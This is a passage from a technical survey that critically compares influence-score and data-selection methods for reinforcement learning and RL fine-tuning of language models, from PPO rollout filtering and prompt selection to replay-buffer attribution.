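A token score estimates the effect of leaving that token's term out of the update, not what would have happened if the policy had written a different token, which could have changed the rest of the response and its reward.

The scores also miss interactions between tokens. Suppose a behavior consists of two rare tokens in a row, each with probability 0.1, and training on one response doubles both probabilities. The behavior's frequency rises from 1% to 4%, but either token's update alone would raise it only to 2%. Leaving out either update therefore lowers the final frequency by two percentage points, and these two reductions add up to four points, although the total gain was three. First-order scores give each token one point, for a total of two.

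Training on a token can also change which responses the policy samples later, and this effect is harder to measure than the direct effect of the update. When Wang, Yu and colleagues trained on only the high-entropy tokens, the policy stayed less certain overall, and the 32B model's benchmark answers were about 24% longer. Later rounds therefore trained on different responses, and some of the gain may have come from those responses rather than directly from the selected updates. A researcher could separate the two effects by masking the same tokens in two runs, one that replays a fixed log of responses and one that samples new responses, and comparing the results.

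## Trials that drop low-scoring rollouts

If influence scores identify records or responses that push the policy the wrong way, dropping those with low scores should improve training. Three trials have tested this with PPO and all report gains, but each tests a filtering rule as a whole, not the individual scores.

### Filtering each buffer

Hu and colleagues' iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) adds one step to PPO. After the policy fills its buffer, IIF scores every record against the return target, drops a share $p$ of the records with negative scores, and trains on the rest. The new policy then collects the next buffer. To save time, IIF computes each score only once, using the parameters from the start of the round, instead of recomputing it on each of PPO's ten passes.

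The first trials each covered a single training round. They compared two runs from the same policy and buffer, one trained on all the records and one trained without the negatively scored ones. Removing those records usually raised the return after the round, while removing a similar number at random usually lowered it.

In full runs on six control tasks, IIF matched PPO's best return in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. It also took 29% to 72% less time, because training on fewer records saved more time than the scoring took. Removing records at random did worse than plain PPO. Each result averages three seeds and uses the best $p$ for that task, from 50% on FrozenLake down to 6.25% on a walking robot, so the reported savings are probably somewhat optimistic.

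The language-model test was detoxification. GPT-Neo 2.7B wrote 30-token continuations of short prompts, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. IIF dropped about half the responses in each round, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. It also reached a higher final reward than PPO with only 49% as many rounds. Overall, training was about four times as fast.

With the ordinary return target, IIF improved quickly at first but ended level with PPO. The gains came from the whole-response version of that target.

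### Scoring against worked solutions

Shu and colleagues apply the idea to reasoning, with a method called I-PPO. Each buffer holds 512 responses, eight for each of 64 questions. The target is the likelihood of a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer. I-PPO drops every response with a negative score and weights each of the others by

$$w_i=\frac{s_i}{\text{mean of the remaining scores}},$$

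where $s_i$ is the response's score. A response with twice the average score therefore counts twice as much in the update.

They trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. The table gives the percentage of sampled answers that were correct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the physics problems in OlympiadBench.

| Model | GSM8K, PPO | GSM8K, I-PPO | OlympiadBench, PPO | OlympiadBench, I-PPO |
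|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 40.3 | 46.1 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62.0 | 68.4 | 11.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.1 | 69.9 | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| Phi-3-4B | 67.7 | 73.4 | 15.5 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 55.7 | 68.3 | 16.1 | 21.6 |

The chance that at least one of several samples was right rose much less, by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points on GSM8K. I-PPO seems to mainly make the models more consistent on problems they could already sometimes solve. Shu and colleagues report significant improvements in 36 of 45 comparisons, but they calculated their standard errors by running each trained model five times. Those errors appear to measure noise in the evaluation and not the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

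On Rho-1B, dropping half the responses at random gave worse results than I-PPO, and so did keeping the filter but removing the weights. A separate model trained to grade reasoning steps did about as well as I-PPO on the mathematics questions but failed on the physics and social questions.

As training continued, more responses received negative scores, and a run ended when none scored positive. For Rho-1B on GSM8K, that happened after 382 steps. Scoring took about 0.12 seconds per response, or a minute per buffer, which made early steps slower than PPO's, but late steps were faster.

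Shu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning behind correct answers. In mathematics, it found that 23% to 30% of the negatively scored correct answers skipped essential steps, compared with 11% to 19% of the positively scored ones. The scores therefore carry some information about reasoning quality, but the figures also imply that GPT-4o found no fault in most of the correct answers I-PPO discarded.

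Some of the dropped rollouts may have used a different method from the worked solutions. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) reward correct answers for having gradients similar to those of an expert's solution. On six problems with clearly distinct methods, the average similarity was 0.45 for correct answers that used the expert's method and 0.13 for those that used another. Their measure is a cosine computed from the model's output layer only, so it differs from I-PPO's score. Still, a score of this kind can be useful for training even if it measures an episode's resemblance to a reference more than its effect on the policy.

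### Looking several rounds ahead

Liu and colleagues designed RINSE to catch records whose effects show up only after several rounds. It works through training in windows:

1. Train normally for up to five rounds, ending the window early if the average return falls.
2. Score every record in the window by its estimated effect on the window's last policy, using the optimization-only version of RL-IF.
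3. Select a share $\rho$ of the harmful records for removal.
4. Go back to the parameters at the start of the window and retrain on the recorded data without those records.

The last step is a fixed-log replay, and the resulting policy collects the next window's data. In tests on two simulated robots, windows longer than about five rounds gave no further benefit.

On six control tasks, RINSE matched PPO's performance with 42.8% fewer rollouts on average (the per-task figures average closer to 44%). IIF needed about 32% fewer than PPO in the same trial. RINSE also had the highest peak return on every task, though all three methods came close to the maximum on FrozenLake. On Ant, a four-legged robot task, RINSE reached 1,643, compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for PPO, but RINSE's result had a standard error of 409 over three seeds.

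Part of the gain over PPO may come from the windows rather than the scores. When Liu and colleagues fixed the window length, training on Ant and the walking robot became slow and erratic. Ending a window when returns fall lets RINSE redo a bad stretch, which PPO can't do. Their test of different discard shares uses plain PPO as the zero case, but a better comparison would be a replay with the same windows and nothing removed.

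### Why IIF looks slower in the later trial

In the RINSE trial, IIF took 10% longer than PPO on Ant and 33% longer on FrozenLake. RINSE took 3% and 16% longer than PPO on the same tasks. Most of these differences are within about 1.3 standard errors of zero, and only IIF on Ant was clearly slower than PPO. But Hu and colleagues had found that IIF saved time on every task they tried, including FrozenLake.

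For the three tasks that appear in both trials, the table shows what IIF needed to match PPO's peak return, as a percentage of what PPO needed. The earlier trial's data figures for FrozenLake and BipedalWalker are derived from its runtimes.

| Task | Data, Hu and colleagues | Time, Hu and colleagues | Data, Liu and colleagues | Time, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 79% | 69% | 51% | 105% |
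| LunarLander | 58% | 56% | 55% | 80% |
| BipedalWalker | 72% | 71% | 74% | 94% |

IIF saved data in both trials, and the savings were close on two of the tasks. But dividing time by data suggests that a round of IIF took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as a round of PPO in the later trial, and slightly less time than a round of PPO in the original one. The trials therefore differ mostly in how long the scores took to compute. Liu and colleagues don't break down IIF's runtime on these tasks, so the source of the extra time is unclear.

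The two trials also used different forms of PPO. Hu and colleagues used the clipped objective, while Liu and colleagues replaced clipping with a KL penalty and tuned its strength for each task. The best strength on FrozenLake was zero, so PPO ran with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. The other main settings for FrozenLake were the same in both trials: 2,048 records per buffer, ten passes, SGD with a learning rate of 0.005, and removal of half the negative records. Without clipping, a bad record can keep changing the policy on every pass, so a filter may have more damage to prevent. That could explain the larger data saving on FrozenLake, although three seeds are too few to be confident.

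A more basic problem with RINSE is that each round takes longer, because it trains on each window twice and computes scores in between. Liu and colleagues report that this adds 62% to 128% to the time of a normal round. If a method adds 100%, it has to halve the number of rounds to finish in the same time. These figures don't match all of their reported totals. On Ant, using 75% of the data with rounds that take 2.12 times as long would take 159% of PPO's time, but they report 103%. RINSE would compare better on a physical robot, where episodes are much harder to collect than in a simulator.

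On detoxification, RINSE was more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. But Liu and colleagues discarded 10% of responses with both methods, whereas Hu and colleagues had discarded about half in their IIF trial. Discarding half had halved the time per round, which produced much of IIF's original fourfold gain, and IIF lost that saving in the later trial. Liu and colleagues also trained small adapter matrices without clipping, and used 64 responses per round instead of 256.

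### What a successful filter proves

Suppose a filter removes 100 records, 60 harmful and 40 helpful, with effects of equal size. Training improves as much as if the filter had removed only 20 harmful records. But a developer who blamed a failure on one of the removed records would have a good chance of being wrong, because the filter misjudged 40% of them.

The gain might also have little to do with what individual records caused. Several other explanations are possible, and the controls test only some of them:

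| Possible source of the gain | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less data and fewer updates | Remove records at random | Worse than PPO in the IIF trial and worse than I-PPO |
| Removal of bad advantage estimates | Remove records by advantage error | As good as IIF on FrozenLake, no better than PPO on MiniGrid |
| More weight on surprising records | Sample records by the value function's prediction error | Nearly as good as IIF on FrozenLake, worse than PPO on LunarLander |
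| Larger steps in the same direction | PPO with a higher learning rate | Not reported |
| Stopping at a better time | PPO stopped at the same step | Not reported |
| Extra information from a validation set | PPO with added training on that set | Not reported |

Random removal rules out the simplest explanation, that PPO was training too much on each buffer and any smaller buffer would have helped, but influence filtering could still have helped by making the update steps larger. Suppose 60 records each push a parameter up by one unit and 40 each push it down by one unit, for a total push of 20 units up. Dropping half of the records that push it down raises the total to 40, and dropping all of them raises it to 60. Dropping 20 records at random would lower it to about 16. Influence filtering can therefore act like a higher learning rate in a way that random removal cannot. Larger steps are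 a weaker explanation for runs with Adam, which largely adjusts for gradient size, and Hu and colleagues also capped the size of each minibatch gradient.

As a control on FrozenLake, Hu and colleagues dropped records whose advantage had the opposite sign to its Monte Carlo estimate, starting with the largest errors. This did about as well as IIF, so correcting for bad advantage estimates could account for the whole gain on that task. On MiniGrid, the same rule did worse than PPO. It is unclear from the experiment whether the gradient scores capture something more or the Monte Carlo estimates were too noisy in a task with many more states.

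For I-PPO, the validation set is the most serious alternative. Plain PPO sees only whether an answer is right, while I-PPO also compares each response with worked solutions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, describe this sort of filtering without any reference to causes. A small set of target data gives a desired direction $\hat g_\star$, and the training batch limits the steps the model may take to some set $U$. The model then takes the closest allowed step:

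$$u=\arg\min_{u\in U}\|u-\hat g_\star\|^2.$$

Training on the target data alone would risk overfitting, and training on the whole batch might move the model in the wrong direction. Filtering the batch is a compromise. On this account, I-PPO is an indirect way of learning from the worked solutions, and it could learn from them well even if its scores were poor estimates of each response's effect on the final policy.

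I-PPO may also mostly be keeping successes and dropping failures. If a wrong answer shares much of its wording and layout with the worked solutions, making that answer less likely tends to make the solutions less likely too, so the answer gets a negative score. Filtering on the reward alone would test this.

The single-round tests come closest to causal evidence. Both versions start from the same policy and buffer, so the tests show that a group of negatively scored records lowered the return after that round. They don't show that each record in the group lowered the return, or that the effect lasted. Full runs can't establish either point, because the final difference reflects all the rounds of filtering.

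All three trials also measure performance. A developer investigating an unwanted behavior needs to score episodes by their effect on that behavior, and a filter that raises the average return is only indirect evidence that such scores would be accurate.

### Why removing every negative record can backfire

Removing all the negative records did not give the best results in several tests, although it should if the scores are correct. On LunarLander, removing 12.5% of the negative records reduced the rounds IIF needed by 28% on average, while removing all of them reduced the rounds by only 9%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Liu and colleagues found that removing half or all of the negative records gave a lower final return than plain PPO.

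Hu and colleagues suggest that the cause is non-additivity. For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, both currently zero, and its loss is half the squared distance to the point $(1,0)$, so the loss starts at 0.5. One record pushes the policy by $(1,2)$ and another by $(-0.1,-2)$. The second record has a negative score because it pushes slightly away from the goal. But it also cancels the first record's sideways push, so averaging the two moves the policy to $(0.45,0)$ and lowers the loss to about 0.15. Without the second record, the policy moves to $(1,2)$ and the loss rises to 2.

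Scores near zero also have the least certain signs, because a small error can flip them. The most negative records are more likely to be truly harmful, so a filter that drops only those avoids many mistakes.

On MiniGrid, removing all the negatively scored records gave an average saving of 75%, more than any of the three smaller shares tested. I-PPO and the original detoxification run also dropped all the negatively scored responses. Hu and colleagues suggest that simple tasks tolerate heavier filtering because they contain more redundant records, but MiniGrid doesn't fit that pattern well, since they count it among the complex tasks. For now, developers have to find the right share by trial on each task.

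## Estimating the value of prompts

Each response occurs in only one training run, but developers fix the set of prompts before training starts. They can therefore train without a given prompt from the first step, in as many runs as they like. A run usually uses each prompt several times, and the policy generates new responses each time.

The value of prompt $p$ for a target function $f$ is then

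$$V(p)=\mathbb{E}[f(\theta_T)\mid\mathcal P]-\mathbb{E}[f(\theta_T)\mid\mathcal P\setminus\{p\}],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the prompt set and each average covers the randomness of whole training runs. Removing a prompt still changes the policy, and so changes the responses to all the other prompts. But those changes belong to the effect, and a prompt that recurs acts more like a permanent shift in the data than a one-time one.

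After removing prompts, the researcher still has to decide what to train on in their place. If 90% of the prompts are removed and the number of training steps stays the same, each remaining prompt appears ten times as often. Differences in results between the full and reduced sets could then come from the added repetition as well as from the choice of prompts.

Prompts are easier than episodes to score, as well as to remove. A prompt's policy gradient is an average over possible responses, so a researcher can reduce the noise in its estimate by sampling more responses at any checkpoint. Adding scores across checkpoints also makes more sense for prompts than for episodes, because training uses the same prompt repeatedly.

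### Influence between two prompts

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, apply this idea to math problems. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward $J(\theta;s)$ is the policy's pass rate on prompt $s$. They define the influence of a training prompt $s_0$ on a test prompt $s_0'$ as

$$\text{Inf}(s_0,s_0')=\nabla_\theta J(\theta;s_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta J(\theta;s_0').$$

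A positive value means that a small step on the first prompt should raise the pass rate on the second. The derivation comes from TracIn and treats a whole pass through the prompts as one large step.

The obstacle is the time needed to generate responses. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a batch size of 128 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens, generation took about 320 seconds per step, while computing the gradients took 36. Scoring every prompt with new responses would therefore be slow. Zhu and colleagues instead sample responses from the starting model $\pi_{\theta_0}$ once, before training, and reuse them:

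$$\hat g(\theta,s_0)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac1{|\tau_k|}\sum_t\hat A_k\,\nabla_\theta\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}{\pi_{\theta_0}(x_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}.$$

This is the gradient of GRPO's objective without clipping, with the starting model in the denominator of the probability ratio. The ratio corrects for how likely the current policy is to write each token, but not for how likely it is to have written the preceding text. A full correction would multiply all the ratios in a response. Since 1,000 ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, a few responses could dominate the estimate.

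Their training method, CROPI, works in phases:

1. Compute each prompt's gradient at the current checkpoint from the stored responses.
2. Keep a random subset of the gradient's coordinates and compress them with a random matrix.
3. Take the cosine similarity with the average gradient of a small validation set.
4. Train with GRPO on the top 10% of prompts, usually for 200 steps, then score all the prompts again.

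Dropping most of a gradient's coordinates before compressing the rest (a sparse random projection) helped preserve which prompts were most similar. In a test on 50 prompts, compressing the full gradients preserved only about 13% of each prompt's closest matches, little better than chance. Dropping 90% of the coordinates first preserved nearly 80%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the projection amplifies rounding errors from 16-bit arithmetic, and that dropping coordinates filters out much of this noise.

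The CROPI paper compares its method with several other ways of choosing prompts from a pool of 47,000. The table gives the 1.5B model's accuracy after 1,000 steps. The targeted benchmarks are GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the validation problems.

| Training prompts | Targeted benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.2% | 25.7% |
| All prompts | 69.4% | 27.1% |
| Random 10%, redrawn each phase | 68.0% | Not reported |
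| Top 10% by learnability, chosen once | 69.1% | 26.5% |
| 10% by pass rate, chosen once | 69.3% | 27.9% |
| Top 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| CROPI | 70.3% | 29.6% |

Selecting prompts by influence only once did no better than the simpler rules, so the advantage seems to depend on rescoring the prompts as the policy changes. Redrawing prompts isn't enough, since redrawing them at random did worse than training on everything. But the random control drew from the whole pool, whereas CROPI scored only the roughly 19,000 prompts that the starting model answered correctly some of the time. A fairer control would draw at random from those prompts.

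Training on all the prompts took 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI. Each CROPI phase added 1.2 hours of scoring to 5.2 hours of training, which reduced the speed-up in time to 2.17 times. That figure appears to leave out the initial sampling. If the starting model generated as many responses per prompt as training uses, the initial sampling would produce as many responses as about 367 training steps and take up to 9.5 hours. Over 2,000 steps, CROPI's best targeted accuracy was 71.1%, against 70.2% for ordinary GRPO, so it mostly reached a similar level sooner. On a 7B model, CROPI led by 1.2 points after 600 steps.

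### How far old responses can be trusted

Zhu and colleagues checked their estimates at step 200 by generating new responses to 50 prompts. For 40 of them, the old and new gradients had a cosine similarity above 0.6. The rankings of each prompt's closest matches agreed much less well. The top tenth based on the old responses and the top tenth based on the new ones overlapped by only 28.8%, compared with about 10% by chance. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the new gradients, which used only eight responses each. Comparing two new sets of responses would show how much.

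The test also covered an easy case. CROPI's last selection used the policy from step 800, which had moved further from the starting model than the policy in the test. All 50 prompts had mixed results under both of the policies that the test compared. A prompt that the starting model always fails has a stored gradient of zero for the rest of the run, even if the policy later learns to solve it sometimes. CROPI can never select that prompt, although it may be among the most useful late in training.

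*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by generating new responses for every candidate and validation prompt in each round, which adds about 65% to the computation. Yang and colleagues argue that old responses can't represent behaviors that emerge during training, but they didn't run CROPI for comparison.

Unlike the I-PPO trial, the GradAlign experiments include training directly on the validation set as a control. This raised accuracy on the validation problems but did not generalize to the test problems, while GradAlign improved accuracy on both. Another experiment targeted an arithmetic game that made up about 12% of the training pool. GradAlign's first selection was 93% game problems, and final accuracy on the game was 34.0%, compared with 10.4% for random selection. With only ten validation problems, GradAlign reached 32.7%.

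These scores seem to work partly by finding prompts that resemble the target. With GSM8K as the validation set, 71 of CROPI's top 100 prompts at the start came from GSM8K's training data, and 99 did by step 800. As with I-PPO, resemblance can help in choosing data even if it doesn't explain what caused a behavior.

### Alignment with the average gradient

RFT-Inf, from Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, needs no validation set. It defines a training example's influence as the effect of its removal on the final training reward. The derivation works back through training one step at a time. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the original run and $\theta_t^{-z}$ those of a run without example $z$. The effect of $z$ by step $t$ is

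$$I_t=J(\theta_t)-J(\theta_t^{-z}).$$

Both runs start from the same model, so $I_0=0$ and the final effect is the sum of the changes $I_t-I_{t-1}$. Each change compares how much the two runs improve in one step. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient over $N$ examples, the original run improves by about $\eta\,\bar g\cdot\bar g$. Without $z$, the update is $\bar g-g_z/N$, and the improvement is about $\eta\,\bar g\cdot(\bar g-g_z/N)$. Subtracting and adding up gives

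$$I_T\approx\frac1N\sum_t\eta_t\,\bar g_t\cdot g_{z,t}.$$

An example scores highly if its gradient aligns with the average gradient throughout training. MoSo, the same group's earlier method for supervised learning, has a formula of the same form.

The subtraction uses the original run's gradients for both runs, so it leaves out the later optimization effects and the sampling effect. RFT-Inf therefore starts from a leave-one-out effect but ends with a sum of one-step effects, much like TracIn. For supervised learning, *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu et al., 2025) keeps a second-order term at each step and reports estimates closer to the results of retraining than those of earlier methods.

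The available error bound for this kind of score is weak. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Data Pruning via Moving-one-Sample-out*, prove a bound for MoSo that includes a term of order $\eta g^2T$, where $g$ is the largest gradient norm and $T$ is the number of steps. The score can't exceed $\eta g^2T/N$. Up to constants, the bound therefore allows an error at least $N$ times the largest possible score, so it can't guarantee that the score has the right sign.

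Comparing with the average also favors typical prompts. Suppose 90 prompts push the parameters in direction $(1,0)$, and 10 prompts that teach a separate skill push them in direction $(0,1)$. The average is $(0.9,0.1)$, so the common prompts score 0.9 and the rare ones 0.1. Keeping the top half would discard every prompt that teaches the second skill. But removing any one common prompt would make little difference, because 89 others push the same way.

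Tan and colleagues report that RFT-Inf improves reward and speeds up convergence. The group's follow-up paper, *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes DIEM, which scores each sample against the current batch's gradient and reweights the batch at every step. DIEM raised average accuracy over GRPO by 1.7 to 3.4 points on four language models and added about 1% to training time.

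The published formulas don't explain that gain. DIEM chooses weights that maximize the batch's total importance while keeping the length of the combined gradient fixed. Each sample's importance is the inner product of its gradient with the original batch gradient, so the total is the inner product of the reweighted gradient with the original one. For a fixed length, this is largest when the two gradients are equal, which happens when every sample has the same weight. Either the implementation differs from the formulas or the improvement comes from something else.

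### Pass rates and learning curves

Most prompt selection uses simpler rules based on pass rates. Learnability, for example, scores a prompt by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its pass rate, and so favors prompts that the policy solves half the time. The rule has some basis in the policy gradient. Let $u_+$ and $u_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability of right and wrong responses. Because the score averages to zero over all responses,

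$$\nabla_\theta J=p(1-p)\,(u_+-u_-).$$

Learnability measures the first factor and ignores the second, which contains the direction of the update. CROPI and GradAlign use cosine similarity, which divides out the first factor and compares directions.

Yang and colleagues built a case where the difference matters by training Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems and replacing the rewards on half of the prompts with coin flips. Such a prompt has an apparent pass rate of about 50%, so $p(1-p)$ is close to its maximum. But the responses marked right are no different on average from those marked wrong, so the expected gradient is zero. They also tested *LearnAlign* (2025), which compares the gradients of training prompts with one another instead of with those of a validation set.

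| Selection rule | Corrupted prompts, first selection | Corrupted prompts, step 100 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |
| LearnAlign | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 37.2% |
| Pass rate closest to 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |

On uncorrupted but low-quality web problems, the differences were much smaller. GradAlign averaged 47.1% on the test sets, random selection 45.0% and the pass-rate rule 44.3%. Pass rates may therefore be adequate for choosing data when the rewards are reliable, but a developer can't use them to detect unreliable rewards.

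LIMR, from Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, uses the whole learning curve. It trains on all the prompts once, records each prompt's reward $r_i^k$ in each pass $k$, and compares it with the average reward $\bar r^k$:

$$s_i=1-\frac{\sum_k(r_i^k-\bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k(1-\bar r^k)^2}.$$

A problem that follows the average curve exactly scores 1, and one that the model always solves scores 0. Keeping only problems that scored above 0.6 left 1,389 of 8,523. Trained on these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 58.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 57.0% after training on the full set and 49.4% after training on a random set of the same size. The method doesn't save computation the first time, because the curves come from a training run on the full set.

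The score measures how closely the model's progress on a prompt follows the average curve, not how training on that prompt affected the model. A held-out problem could follow the curve perfectly and score 1, although its influence would be zero. LIMR's prompts may still be a good training set, since they exclude many problems that the model always or never solves.

The 2026 DIEM trial partially replicated LIMR by including it as a comparison. LIMR raised average accuracy over GRPO by 0.8 to 2.1 points on the four language models. It made no difference on one vision-language model and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on another. Neither the DIEM trial nor the GradAlign trial reran CROPI or RFT-Inf.

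### One prompt, and rewards with no information

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RLVR on a single problem can match RLVR on thousands. The improvement extended to other domains, and the paper concludes that the reasoning ability was already present in the base model.

If many prompts can each draw out the same ability, a prompt's value depends heavily on which other prompts are in the training set. Suppose training on any one of 1,000 prompts would raise accuracy by 30 points, and so would training on all of them. Removing any single prompt changes nothing, so every leave-one-out value is zero, but each prompt appears to be worth the full 30 points when trained on alone. The Shapley value, which averages a prompt's contribution over random subsets of the others, would give each one 0.03 points. Tan and colleagues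 note that Shapley values require a great deal of computation even for supervised learning.

The finding that one problem can be enough is hard to reconcile with LIMR's random control, in which training on 1,389 randomly chosen problems fell almost eight points short of training on the full set. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the single problem was selected and the training settings differed. But they suggest that accuracy after training on a subset depends on more than the information in its prompts.

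Random rewards raise a further difficulty. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with them, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models often failed to improve with random rewards. A random reward has an expected policy gradient of zero, so CROPI's formula would give these prompts no influence. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to PPO-style clipping, which can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. CROPI would miss this effect because it leaves clipping out of its gradients.

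Random rewards don't help every Qwen model in every setup. In the GradAlign trial, Qwen3-8B-Base did far worse when most of its prompts had coin-flip rewards. Even so, a gain after training on a prompt doesn't show that the model learned from the prompt's correct answer. CROPI, GradAlign, DIEM and LIMR were all tested on Qwen models or models derived from them, and LIMR used the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B that improved with random rewards. Training on LIMR's 1,389 problems with random rewards would show how much of its 17.6-point gain over the base model depends on the answers being right.

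## Measuring the influence of stored experiences

Some reinforcement learning agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and keep training on random samples from it. An experience is one recorded step, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. These methods are off-policy, meaning that an agent can learn from actions that earlier versions of it chose. As with prompts, a researcher can remove some of the stored experiences and retrain on the rest.

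Most of these agents train two networks. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values. Training on an experience moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's action in $s'$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards.

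### Leave-one-out on a replay buffer

Hiraoka and colleagues define the influence of an experience as the change in a performance measure when the agent trains on the buffer without it. Their leave-one-out procedure trains fresh networks for as many iterations as the original run, without ever sampling the removed experience. The other experiences stay as recorded, even those the agent collected only because it had trained on the removed one. Rege therefore classifies this work as a form of replay.

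The agent adds about one experience per iteration, so a run of $I$ iterations leaves about $I$ experiences. Each needs its own retraining of $I$ iterations, for a total of $I^2$, which is a trillion iterations for a run of a million iterations.

Besides removing an experience, the procedure as written changes when the others become available. The original agent's buffer grew as it trained, while the retrained agent samples from the finished buffer from the start. Retraining with nothing removed would therefore probably also produce a different agent, and that agent would be a fairer baseline than the original.

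### Training each experience on part of the network

Turn-over dropout avoids the retraining. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, developed it for supervised learning. Ordinary dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step. Turn-over dropout gives each example $z$ a fixed random mask $m$, so that the example always trains the same half of the network. The flipped mask $w$ selects the other half, which the example never trains directly. The estimated influence on a test loss $L$ is

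$$L(f_w)-L(f_m),$$

where $f_m$ and $f_w$ are the two halves. This takes two forward passes, and the program can regenerate each mask from a random seed instead of storing it.

In a sentiment classifier, the flipped half's loss on training examples was close to the loss on unseen test examples, as expected if that half had not learned from them. Scoring 10,000 training examples took 35 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for classical influence functions. The masks lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000 training examples, but only from 90.5% to 90.2% with 20,000.

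Hiraoka and colleagues apply the idea to both of an agent's networks and call the method PIToD. The agent acts with its whole policy but, when it trains on an experience, applies that experience's mask. Single experiences had a negligible effect on performance, so 5,000 consecutive experiences share a mask. Masking individual parameters hurt learning, so the policy and the Q-function each became an ensemble of 20 small networks, and the mask selects which of the 20 each group of experiences trains. An earlier version, in *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2023), protected performance by masking only a tenth of the units, so each experience left a much smaller part of the network untrained.

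An experience can still affect its flipped half indirectly. Suppose group A trains network 1 but not network 2, and group B trains both. The target for B includes the Q-function's prediction, which averages the two networks, so training on B passes some of what network 1 learned from A to network 2. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that the flipped half is unaffected, but they assume that other experiences have a negligible effect on the half that an experience trains. In their longest runs, 300 groups share 20 networks, so each network trains on about 150 groups.

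### Time and accuracy

On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, PIToD took about 39 hours, while leaving out one group at a time would have taken an estimated 462 days. Leaving out one experience at a time would have taken 5,000 times longer, or more than 6,000 years.

Hiraoka and colleagues extrapolated the 462 days from the time per iteration and did not run the retraining, so they could not compare PIToD's scores with real leave-one-out effects. They instead checked whether self-influence had the expected sign, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The half of the Q-function trained on an experience should predict that experience's target better than the other half, and this held for more than 90% of experiences on all four robot tasks. The equivalent check on the policy succeeded for more than 70% of experiences on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and for more than 80% or 90% on each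 of the other three.

These checks show that the masks largely confine what the agent learns from an experience to the intended half. They don't show that the flipped half behaves like an agent retrained without the experience, which is what an influence score should measure.

As training went on, older experiences came to have the largest self-influence on the Q-function, and Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the agent was overfitting to them. Older experiences are also sampled more times. With the four updates per new experience and 256 samples per update that they used, an experience collected 1% of the way through a run is sampled about 4,700 times by the end, and one collected halfway through is sampled about 710 times.

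### Removing harmful experiences

PIToD can also remove a group's influence after training by switching to the group's flipped mask. Hiraoka and colleagues ran ten trials per task and chose the mask that most improved performance. Averaged over the two worst trials for each task, the return on Hopper rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000, and a measure of the Q-function's error on Humanoid fell from about 30 to about 20. Some of the harmful experiences in Hopper showed the robot stumbling or falling.

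The gains may not all come from removing harmful experiences. A flipped mask switches off about half of the 20 networks, so it also removes what those networks learned from every other group. By the end of training on Hopper there are 125 masks to choose from, and the best of these half-sized ensembles might beat a poor full ensemble regardless of their training data. Trying 125 random masks that match no group would test this. Finding the best mask also took up to 3 million extra environment steps, twice as many as the longest training runs.

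In another experiment, Hiraoka and colleagues planted 5,000 harmful experiences halfway through training by multiplying their rewards by −100. On seven of eight tasks, they found with PIToD that these experiences strongly influenced how well the Q-function fit its targets. But when they measured influence on the Q-function's error in predicting real returns, the planted experiences appeared helpful and some of the others appeared harmful. They suspect that the planted experiences disrupted learning from the rest. A developer who deleted the experiences that scored worst on this second measure would have kept the planted ones and removed some of the others.

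### Two studies of fixed datasets

Attribution is simpler when the agent collects no new data. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) studies off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. It defines a transition's influence as the change in this estimate when the transition is removed and the evaluated policy is kept fixed.

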